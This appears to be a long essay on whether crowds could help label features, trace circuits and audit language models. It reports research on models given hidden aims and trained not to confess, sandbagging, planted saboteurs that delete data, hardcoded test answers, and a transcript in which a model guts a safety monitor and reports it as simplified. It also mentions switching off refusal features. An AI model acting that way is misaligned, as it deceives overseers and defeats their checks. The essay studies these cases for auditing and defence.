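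These human costs are also too low because they assume that workers look at pictures. Most of Neuronpedia's features come from language models, so workers would have to read text. Transluce's web passages were 65 tokens long, or about 50 words, and reading 15 of them would take around three minutes rather than the 15 seconds assumed for pictures. At the same hourly pay, a single look at every feature would cost about $43 million and the full test about $1.6 billion.

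Having people check better labels would cost even more. On ResNet-50, Linear Explanations scored 0.24 by SigLIP's measure when limited to one concept per neuron, and 0.38 when it could combine several. The combined labels had 4.7 concepts on average, and *Beyond Top Activations* points out that each concept needs its own judgments. At the study's prices, a full test of one such label would cost about $10.

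AI models can therefore label everything for less than a crowd would charge to look at it briefly. They had largely done so by March 2025, when Lin's database already had more than 50 million explanations. Using a crowd now makes sense only for a smaller job that people do better than the models.

### Checking a sample

People could estimate how many of the machine's labels are right without looking at all of them. If they test n labels chosen at random and a share p of them pass, the margin of error is about

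1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 labels, the margin of error is at most 3.1 percentage points, whether the database holds 60 million features or 600 million. Checking that many labels would cost $2,160 for image features at the study's prices, and would take about 1,800 hours and cost $26,000 for text. A small, careful team could do the work in a few months, so it hardly needs a crowd.

People aren't clearly better at judging explanations either. For image features, it takes hundreds of votes per explanation to do much better than SigLIP. The formula accounts for chance in which labels are sampled, but not for workers' mistakes in judging them. The result would also be an overall error rate, which can't be used to identify which of the other 59,999,000 labels are wrong.

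*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) suggests a way to divide the work. Crowds can measure recall with the least work, because they need to look only at the few inputs that activate a neuron strongly and say whether the label fits them. To measure precision, a generative model could produce new examples of the concept, and researchers would test whether the neuron responds to them. If the dalmatian neuron were labeled "animal", people would approve the label because it fits every dalmatian. The label would prove too broad when the neuron failed to respond to the model's images of cats and horses.

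### Providing the answers that machines learn from

Scoring methods need something to check them against. Part of this comes from the network itself, since anyone can run it and see whether a neuron was active, and part can come from a practical test. *Beyond Top Activations* used explanations to pick neurons for recognising kinds of picture that the network had not been trained to name, such as the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 image collection. Neurons picked with Linear Explanations did best and those picked with Describe-and-Dissect did worst. This test needed no human ratings, and its result matches the crowd's ranking of the two methods.

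Only people can show whether an explanation makes sense to people. Choi and colleagues propose asking people to predict activations from a description, then training the simulator on those predictions so that it stops rewarding wording that only a machine can use. Their simulator's first round of training used about 105,000 pairs of a description and a passage. At one minute per pair, people would need around 1,760 hours to make that many predictions, which is well within reach of a crowd. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 76,000 usable responses for a single study.

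Of all the jobs here, this one has the strongest case for using many people, because it aims to learn how people in general read an explanation. It is also temporary, because once a simulator predicts human answers well, it needs new answers only for occasional checks. Zoobot similarly took over from the Galaxy Zoo volunteers who had trained it.

### Rare languages and local knowledge

A feature might respond to a proverb in Quechua, or to a brand name that is an insult in one city. The model writing the explanation may have seen too few examples to recognise this, but a worldwide crowd could include someone who does.

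The argument is plausible, but the crowd studies so far can't test it. The workers in *Beyond Top Activations* were all in the United States. The study's statistical methods can correct for careless mistakes but not for missing knowledge, and recruiting more of the same workers wouldn't add knowledge they lack, such as Quechua.

For widely used languages, models are probably already better than people at explaining features. GPT-4o-mini spotted "ab" across English, Russian and Italian, where a reader who knew only English would have had half the clues. A fair test would have native speakers and a current model explain features that respond mainly to text in a rare language, then score both sets of explanations on new text. If the speakers scored higher, a project would need perhaps a few dozen of them per language, and the open call could help find them.

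### Deciding which features matter

Somebody also has to decide whether a hiring model may use an applicant's address, or which of a million features deserve a closer look. We can't measure whether people are better than models at deciding about the address, because there is no correct answer to compare against. The reason for people to decide is that they have to live with the consequences. A model might predict what most people would say, but checking the prediction would mean asking real people, and who they were would matter more than how many were asked.

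Choosing what deserves a closer look is partly a skill. There is some evidence about this skill, but it comes from professional researchers choosing methods and projects, not from amateurs choosing features.

Machines now do very well when a score defines success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would cure small models of faults such as deception or sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. For each of several benchmarks, they measured

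share of the gap closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

and combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. A method that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results and trying again.

The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in technical AI safety and had each published on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The best machine method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea improved every benchmark while leaving the model's general abilities intact.

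The contest favored the machine, because the people got one attempt and could not see how it turned out, while the machine's result was the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to call it a direct comparison, and add that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. The result of a second experiment is harder to dismiss. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

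AI models are also getting better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. They recruited 24 experts in all and compared each model with the best expert attempt at each problem. They measured efficiency by how much computing a model or expert needed to reach a given result. The leading models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then.

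In both studies, somebody else had already chosen the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge which research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety projects. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

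The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 per cent of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77 per cent of the time. With 92 pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten points, and most of the results were hard to distinguish from guessing. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

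People have an advantage in this test because the correct answer is whatever other people in the same field preferred. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results. If the researchers follow the same fashion or share a prejudice, a model that ignored it would score lower. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. So the result shows that models don't yet share experts' preferences, but it is weaker evidence that the experts choose better research.

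That uncertainty affects any job where nobody can check the answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look convincing but contain errors that both people and AI agents overlook. Giving people the final judgment would not help with such errors, whether those people were a few experts or thousands of volunteers.

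Baig and colleagues did find that discussion made human judgments more consistent. The researchers agreed on 53 per cent of comparisons before they talked to one another. Afterwards, they agreed on 68 per cent of the judgments they felt strongly about. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Mechanical Turk workers can't discover this sort of mistake because they never speak to one another, whereas FlyWire's volunteers could because every annotation carried its contributor's name.

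## Can tracing circuits be divided among many people?

FlyWire's volunteers could discuss a neuron because they all worked on the same map. People tracing a model's circuits would need to talk even more, because it is hard to tell what one part does without knowing what its neighbours do.

Researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem when they studied how language models add. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active when a model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. In the example passages, an answer ending in 5 came next, so the researchers first thought the feature meant "the answer ends in 5". But a feature with that meaning would also be active for 7 + 8. The feature they had found was only one of several that feed into the more general feature.

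The researchers could correct the mistake because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could plot the feature's activity on every one. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, and the researchers wonder how much worse their labels for refusal features must be.

A volunteer classifying galaxies can answer from one picture. Someone given a single feature from a circuit sees only part of what they need, like an Eyewire player whose cube was too small to show where a bipolar cell's branches went.

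### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's method draws an attribution graph for one word of a model's output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out the state first or has memorised the answer.

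The software begins by replacing the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds a model's activity at one point, whereas a transcoder predicts the neurons' output from their input. This lets researchers calculate directly how one feature affects another. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

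The strength of the connection between two active features is

strength = a × w

where a is the earlier feature's activation on this prompt and w is the weight that connects it to the later one. The strengths of all the connections into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total passes a threshold. The graph also has "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections.

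The software then prunes the graph. It converts each connection into a share of the later feature's total input, ignoring plus and minus signs, and adds up every route through the graph:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A is the table of direct shares, A² covers influence through one intermediate feature, A³ covers influence through two, and B is the total influence. Suppose a Dallas feature supplies 60 per cent of the input to a Texas feature, which supplies half the input to a feature for saying "Austin". If the Dallas feature also supplies 10 per cent of the "Austin" feature's input directly, its total influence on that feature is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.4. The software drops features that have little influence on the answer.

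Someone has to decide how many nodes to prune. On one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues tried, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87 out of 1, while heavy pruning left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

People then label the features by hand. Features that respond to a particular word, or that make the model say one, are fairly easy to label. Those in the middle layers are more abstract, and the researchers often needed to look at a feature's connections as well as its example passages. They sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

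They also had to put features into groups, and the right grouping depends on the prompt. When the model makes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. On a prompt about capital letters, the same three features might belong in separate groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping, but none produced all the groups they needed. (Birardi's method came later.)

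The simplified Dallas graph has a handful of groups. "Dallas" feeds "Texas", which combines with "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut also leads directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

So far this describes the replacement model, and the real model may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore kept their labels and groups fixed and intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

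### What a beginner could do

Nobody seems to have tested beginners on these steps, but the descriptions suggest a rough division.

| Step | Who does it now | Could a beginner do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a prompt | A researcher | Yes, though most prompts lead nowhere |
| Compute the graph | Software | No person needed |
| Prune it | Software, with a setting that a person chooses | Yes, by using the default |
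| Label the features | People, sometimes starting from automated labels | Probably, for features tied to particular words |
| Group the features | People, with some automation | Only with training |
| Test the account | A person designs the test and software runs it | Could predict results, but would need training to design tests |

The steps a beginner can do are mostly the ones that software can do with the least help. The steps in the middle are difficult and take a while even for experts. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that they took a few hours of human effort per circuit, for prompts of only tens of words. By comparison, Zooniverse volunteers typically spent less than half an hour on the days they took part.

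Lindsey and colleagues judged that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If "a few hours" means three, and failures take as long as successes, each usable account takes about 12 hours.

One reason tracing fails is that the graphs treat attention as fixed. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active just after that option, but it did not show how the model had picked 1945. Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to attention, so the success rate may have improved.

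Tracing also failed on a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, which the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A safety team would especially want to understand prompts like this one.

### Fifty interns and a head each

The most literal plan for dividing up a model predates these tools. Buck Shlegeris, who ran interpretability research at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, described an "interpretability mine" in *Answer to 'How might a herd of interns help with AI…'* (2022). Fifty interns would take a three-week course and then spend the rest of their internship explaining parts of a model such as GPT-2.

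The parts he meant were attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. He joked that GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of 48 layers, so 50 interns who each took a new head every day would finish in 11 days. No version of GPT-2 has the 576 heads this implies. The smallest has 144 (12 layers of 12), which would take 50 interns about three days, and the largest has 1,200 (48 layers of 25), which would take them 24 days.

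The slip doesn't affect his argument, because a shortage of labour was never the obstacle. Shlegeris wrote that the plan lacked a good definition of what it means to interpret an attention head, and a way to judge the interns' explanations. It also needed an organisation that could run it and tools that a bright undergraduate could use. He gave a 30 per cent chance that by July Redwood would wish it had the interns. When somebody asked him later, he said he was glad Redwood hadn't hired them.

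Giving each person one head can also lead to wrong conclusions. Redwood's researchers had studied how GPT-2 small completes "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to" with "Bob". They identified the heads that seemed mainly responsible and removed their influence, but the model still did the task almost as well, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate. An intern who removed one of those heads to test it could easily conclude that it did nothing.

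### What the group efforts produced

By that autumn, Redwood thought it had a partial answer to the grading problem. Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022), in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, invited applications for a paid programme in Berkeley that winter. They planned for 30 to 50 people, each staying at least a month. Applicants needed some Python and linear algebra, but no interpretability experience.

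Redwood required every participant to test serious work with a method called causal scrubbing before submitting it for internal review. A researcher states what information each part of the model uses, and software replaces a part's activity with its activity on other text that contains the same information. For example, if some features carry only which state a city is in, then their activity from a sentence about Houston should work just as well in the sentence about Dallas. If the model's answers get much worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If they don't, the explanation has passed the test but hasn't been confirmed.

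Participants spent the first week repeating work whose results Redwood already knew, including part of the Bob and Alice study, much as Foldit's beginners practised on proteins of known structure. The participants then chose behaviours to explain in small groups and criticised one another's findings. So Redwood had given up the idea of assigning each person one attention head and was having people work on questions about the whole model.

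Redwood Research's website describes the programme's aims and standard of evidence but lists no results. Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt give the fullest account of what followed in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026. Shlegeris recalls doubting, during the programme's holiday week, whether this kind of research made sense. Greenblatt says they had become much more pessimistic even before the programme began. They felt that published papers had given them an exaggerated idea of how well anyone understood these models, and for most practical goals they could think of an easier method that didn't need detailed explanations. Redwood soon moved to other work.

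This makes REMIX a poor test of whether many people can share the work. Its organisers came to doubt the value of the explanations, and would have doubted them just as much if three experts had produced them. Shlegeris had also warned in the announcement that researchers had picked behaviours unusually easy to explain. When Redwood looked at how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found a huge number of small effects, which he suspected was more typical.

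Redwood's next big success, a paper on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, took two or three people about four months. On the podcast, Greenblatt says he thinks it went quickly because so few people owned it, and that many projects slow down because they have too many. Shlegeris replied that they had gained a lot by working in parallel, since he built one test setting while Greenblatt ran experiments in another, but they were two colleagues who both knew the whole project.

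Hackathons take much less time. Lo's *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons*, which used GPT-3 and other tools to describe neurons, came third in the judges' choice at one hackathon. The ranking was based on four ratings. One judge liked the project but thought the descriptions missed nuance, and pointed out that one of the neurons responded to the "1" in "Page: 1" in a particular document format. The judge must have already known that neuron or checked it. A few experts can check a weekend's entries this closely, but not thousands of entries.

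Others have tried to divide up the field's questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online table with the same title as the paper by Sharkey and colleagues, gives each problem a number and a difficulty grade. One problem is to find out whether a three-layer model fixes particular mistakes that a two-layer model makes. Another is simply to find text with interesting patterns, see what a model does unusually well on, and try to work out how.

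Since 29 May 2025, anyone has been able to trace a circuit without building the tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software, *circuit-tracer*, that works on popular open models. It computes a graph, lets people annotate it in a browser and runs the interventions. Neuronpedia hosts a website where people can explore graphs, and save and share their own. But there seems to be no public count of how many graphs they have made, or of how many of their explanations have been tested.

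The field was small when these efforts began. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that perhaps 50 people in the world worked full time on this kind of interpretability, 17 of them on its own team. Shlegeris's mine would have employed about that many interns two years earlier, and any programme of that size was bound to run short of supervisors.

### Why the pieces don't add up to a map

The most natural way to divide circuit tracing is by prompt, since each prompt has its own graph and people can work on them independently. In that respect it could resemble Eyewire, which divided its work into thousands of cubes. But Eyewire's cubes fitted together, because a neuron's branch that left one cube had to enter the next. FlyWire's trained volunteers had a further advantage, because each correction they made was kept for everyone.

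Two people who trace different prompts may find it hard to tell whether they have found the same circuit. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature for saying "during" covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders split the word into narrower features. Twelve contributors could therefore produce twelve correct graphs with no "during" feature appearing in all of them, and somebody would have to work out what the graphs have in common.

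A mass game would make this worse by producing graphs faster than anyone could combine them. A small community whose members know one another's work has a better chance of combining them, and REMIX's planners considered a shared wiki where people could cross-reference their observations about each part of a model. Members would need patience and training, and would be more like FlyWire's paid staff than people who play a game for a few minutes at a time.

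### Could an intervention keep score?

Of the five conditions for a crowd project, circuit tracing most obviously lacks an easy outside check, but interventions might provide one. A player would study a graph, predict how suppressing or swapping a group of features will change the model's output, and then run the test. The model's actual output would show whether the prediction was right, whereas Neuronpedia's game relies on a second model's interpretation of the player's English.

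Players would soon find ways to score easy points, though. A player could put every active feature into a group named "Texas" and safely predict that suppressing the group will spoil the answer. The scoring would have to favour small groups and include swaps that should not change the answer, such as replacing Dallas with Houston.

A correct prediction can also support the wrong label. Suppose the "Texas" group consists of features for saying "Austin", and its California counterpart of features for saying "Sacramento". Swapping them would still change the answer to "Sacramento". To tell the difference, somebody has to ask the model another question, such as the postal abbreviation of the state containing Dallas. Swapping state features should change "TX" to "CA", while swapping features for saying capitals should not. A good game would therefore include some tests that players don't choose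 and can't see until they have committed to an explanation.

Professional researchers are not that strict with themselves. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. They usually changed several features at once, checked whether the effects went in the right direction, tried the change over different ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. That is reasonable when exploring, but players with the same freedom could keep trying until something worked. The way the software applies a change also guarantees some effects inside the model, which is one reason Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on the model's final output.

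Even a good explanation will sometimes fail a test. When Haiku was given 36 + 59, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made it answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. A fair score would therefore need many tests per explanation. Each test takes little compute on a small open model, so cost is less of a problem than it was for Lin.

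It is harder to tell whether the players would add anything, because the software already calculates how much each feature should influence every other. Ameisen and colleagues compared these predictions with the effects of switching features off, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. A player who copied the predictions from the graph would therefore do quite well without understanding it. To avoid repeating the mistake of Quantum Moves, a circuit game should publish the score of the software's own predictions next to the players' scores from the start.

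People would have more room to beat it on prompts that the graph does not cover. Each graph describes one prompt, so it does not directly show whether the Texas features will matter in a question about Houston's weather or a recipe for chilli. Somebody who understands what the features mean should be able to predict that. An AI agent with the same tools might also be able to, and it could run hundreds of interventions in the time a person takes to read the labels.

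## Could crowd labelling help to audit a large language model?

Unlike someone tracing a circuit, who already knows which behaviour to explain, an auditor may not know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Good labels might help, because a person browsing a model's features could notice one that it shouldn't have. Nobody seems to have tested this with a crowd, but several groups have tested whether examining a model's internals helps small teams and AI agents to find faults.

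### Four teams and a hidden aim

In 2025 Anthropic gave a language model a secret aim and had four teams of researchers look for it. The aim was to please reward models, the automatic graders that developers often use to train models, even where the graders' preferences were mistaken. Anthropic had also trained the model not to admit this. The teams had three days. Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

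*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. The team that failed could only send messages. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the winning teams had made productive use of interpretability tools. But the winning teams could also search the training data, which included documents about the graders' flaws, and finding those documents gave a team most of the answer. The exercise therefore can't show how much of their success came from the features and how much from the data.

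People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent that could play it repeatedly. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent could talk to the model, search the training data and look at features. It used the features mostly to find ideas to test. In one example, it suspected from the features that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

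The agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to stick to an early idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and used another layer of software to combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. If the runs had failed independently, at least one in a group of just four would have succeeded 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). So either the agents were failing in the same way, or the software often failed to recognise the right answer when one of them had it, and crowds have both problems too.

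Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. This is better evidence for features than the human exercise, because the researchers could repeat the game with different tools. But they had developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on other models.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One copy made up citations about AI safety, for example, and another quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained one copy on example conversations and another on documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train models not to confess, making a separate version of each copy with each method, which gave 56 models in all.

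The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
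| The model's own guesses at what a user would write next | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the auditor had supplied | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which adjusts the model's activity to make it more truthful | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. Each used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts, and without that second model they did no better than ordinary conversation.

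The sparse autoencoder tool showed the 50 most active features at each token of 50 general questions. Another language model filtered out tokens whose features had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tool gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

The autoencoder did help with particular faults. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent detected this in one run out of 16 by conversation alone, and in eight with the autoencoder, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it detected the fault in 15 runs with either of two tools that needed no access to the model's internals.

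One model cheated at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found a feature in it labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of following it up. A skilled person or a stronger agent might have pursued it.

### What features add before a release

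Anthropic already uses tools of this kind when it writes system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) quote claims from recent cards, such as that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". They then test how well such tools help to explain behaviour whose causes a researcher can check.

Their software searched transcripts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model made a coding mistake that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent it. The software ran each edited prompt 30 times and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

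Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it had only the transcript, and in others it could also consult a tool, such as a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output mostly described what was already visible in the transcript and almost never contained causal claims.

The behaviours in this test were simpler than most in system cards, and a feature might be more informative when a model does something elaborate, such as fooling a grader. A feature may also reveal things that no transcript can, such as whether a model has recognised a situation as a test. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with somebody who has read only the transcript. That makes it hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

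Another test of Anthropic's pre-release audits used behaviour alone. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who often does these audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

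The automated tester's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations had nearly always flagged the sabotage, but it left these flags out when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. This was an easy case, because none of the saboteurs had been trained to hide. Still, the researcher helped by carefully reading conversations that software had picked out, and feature labels played no part.

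### The argument, step by step

For crowd labels to expose a fault in a model, five things have to go right. The fault has to leave a recognisable feature, and the autoencoder has to find it. The label has to be accurate. The auditor has to come across that label among all the others. Finally, it has to change the auditor's verdict, which means that cheaper tests would have missed the fault. If p₁ to p₅ are the chances of these steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, then

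chance that the labels expose the fault = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Nobody knows these probabilities, but we can use invented ones to illustrate how much a crowd could add. If every step has an 80 per cent chance of working, the product is 33 per cent. Perfect labels would raise p₃ to 100 per cent and the product to 41 per cent. If the existing labels were right only a quarter of the time, perfect labels would raise the product from 10 to 41 per cent. So a crowd would help most where the automated labels are bad and the other steps work.

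**Does a fault leave a feature?** The regulation sceptic's fault left one, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite other work in which narrow training left clearly readable traces inside a model. They also give this as a reason for caution, because researchers plant a fault by training on a few thousand examples of one thing, while an accidental fault may be spread more thinly. A feature is also visible only when something activates it. One of their models gave people from Anthropic nothing but praise and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that look inside the model helped, presumably because none of the 50 general questions came from someone at Anthropic.

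An autoencoder may miss what an auditor is looking for, because it loses some of the model's activity, as happened with the scrambled request for malware that Haiku refused. There is also evidence that simpler methods often do as well. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something, such as spam or hate speech, from a model's activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes that used an autoencoder's features with probes that used the raw activity. The features gave better results on some data sets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

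Defenders of autoencoders can reply that comparing them with probes is the wrong test. Training a probe requires labelled examples of the thing to be detected, and an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong has none. An autoencoder gives the auditor a list of features to browse without such examples. I think this reply is sound, but Sheshadri and colleagues' agent browsed features in this way and gained little.

 

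The autoencoder in that test came from Goodfire, which had trained it on the ordinary Llama model before anyone planted the faults, so its list of features may not have included any specific to those faults. An auditor with enough computing power could train a new autoencoder on the suspect model, but its features would need new labels.

**Is the label accurate?** A crowd could directly improve accuracy, since many automated labels fail when researchers test them on new text. But a better label would not have helped the agent that ignored the clue about programming problems, because the existing label was good enough.

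**Can the auditor find the right one?** With fifty features at each token, the tool would have produced 50,000 labels before any filtering if the general questions averaged 20 tokens. Many alarming labels would also be innocent. A model needs features for lying, poison and concealment to summarise a crime novel, so these features are evidence of a fault only if they are active when the model is supposed to be doing something else.

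This search looks easier in hindsight. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests. Sparse autoencoders showed promise, but only after the game, when the researchers knew which models had underperformed on purpose. The researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that the method would have won the game.

Features may have changed the auditors' verdict in the hidden-aim exercise. In the later tests, an auditor could usually get the same answer from well-chosen prompts or a careful reading of the transcripts. Features should matter more if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, since an auditor would then learn nothing from its answers. Even so, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues against counting on interpretability as a highly reliable safeguard, and its author used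 to hold the opposite view.

### Every feature, or the few hundred that matter

Labelling every feature makes sense only if the fault could be anywhere and nobody has seen any sign of it. By the labour estimate, this is too much work for people, but AI models can do it for a few million dollars. Both label a feature by looking at text that activates it, so both would miss a backdoor whose trigger phrase appears nowhere in the text they have. The backdoor's feature would look inactive.

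Triage starts with behaviour that already looks suspicious. In a model like Haiku, with about 235 active features per token, ten strange answers of 200 tokens each would involve up to 470,000 activations, many of them of the same features. An expert could compare these with the activations on ordinary answers to similar requests and keep the 300 features that differed most. At the pace of Transluce's expert, 3.6 minutes per feature, one person would need 18 hours to label them. If three people each labelled all 300 independently, they would need 54 hours in total.

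Three people are too few to count as a crowd. The scarce skill is choosing the answers and the comparisons, and a bad choice would leave the labellers with 300 accurate but uninformative descriptions. In the sabotage audit, too, software produced the conversations and an expert decided which ones to read.

More readers could help at that stage. Anthropic's broad testing agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many worrying transcripts, which a person then had to review. At five minutes each, 2,100 transcripts would take one person 175 hours. Fifty trained volunteers could read them all in an afternoon, and might notice oddities that an average score would not show. They would be helping the audit by reading what the model did rather than by labelling its features.

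### Strangers, secrets and saboteurs

The most capable models are mostly closed, so outsiders can't run them on their own computers. A developer could instead send contributors only the passages that activate each feature. But the developer would then choose what its auditors saw, which would defeat much of the purpose of an outside audit.

The passages most relevant to an audit may also be hard to share with a crowd, because they may come from customers' conversations or from training data that the company wants to keep from its competitors. Others would be dangerous to share. If a feature responds to instructions for making a nerve agent, the best examples of it are those instructions. Lin could hide the pornography in GPT-2's passages behind a setting, but hiding the instructions would remove the evidence that labellers need to identify the feature.

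Even harmless-looking labels could help an attacker. If the labels show which features precede a refusal, anyone who downloads an open model can try switching those features off.

Some contributors might also mislabel features on purpose, to keep a fault hidden or to make a rival's model look bad. Suppose an attacker controls a share s of the accounts, and the project assigns three random people to each feature. The attacker wins the majority vote with probability

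3s²(1 − s) + s³

which is 0.7 per cent when s is 5 per cent. Across 10,000 features, that comes to about 73 false labels in random places. But if contributors can choose their own features, as Neuronpedia's players could, two accounts are enough to win any vote of three.

Weighting votes by past accuracy, as Eyewire did, would protect against careless people but not against a patient attacker, who could label thousands of features honestly and lie about one. Assigning features at random and publishing who wrote each label would make this harder. The best protection is to test each label on new text, because a false label should lead to false predictions. A clever attacker would therefore choose a label that is true but dull, such as "legal language" for a feature that responds to one particular lawsuit.

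Labellers may also simply lack the knowledge to spot a problem. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, an engineer asks the model to repair a safety monitor that keeps running out of memory. The model empties the lists of suspicious phrases that the monitor searches for, then reports that it has "simplified the risk detector". A programmer would see at once that the monitor no longer detects anything, but most other people would think the repair had worked. Problems in virology or chemistry would be even harder to spot, and if most labellers missed one, a majority vote would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

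### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies have recently let in a few vetted specialists, which is almost the opposite of using a crowd. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that people from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its promises.

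In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get access much like an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Its evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong and must not own shares in the company, and an open call can't guarantee that participants meet either requirement.

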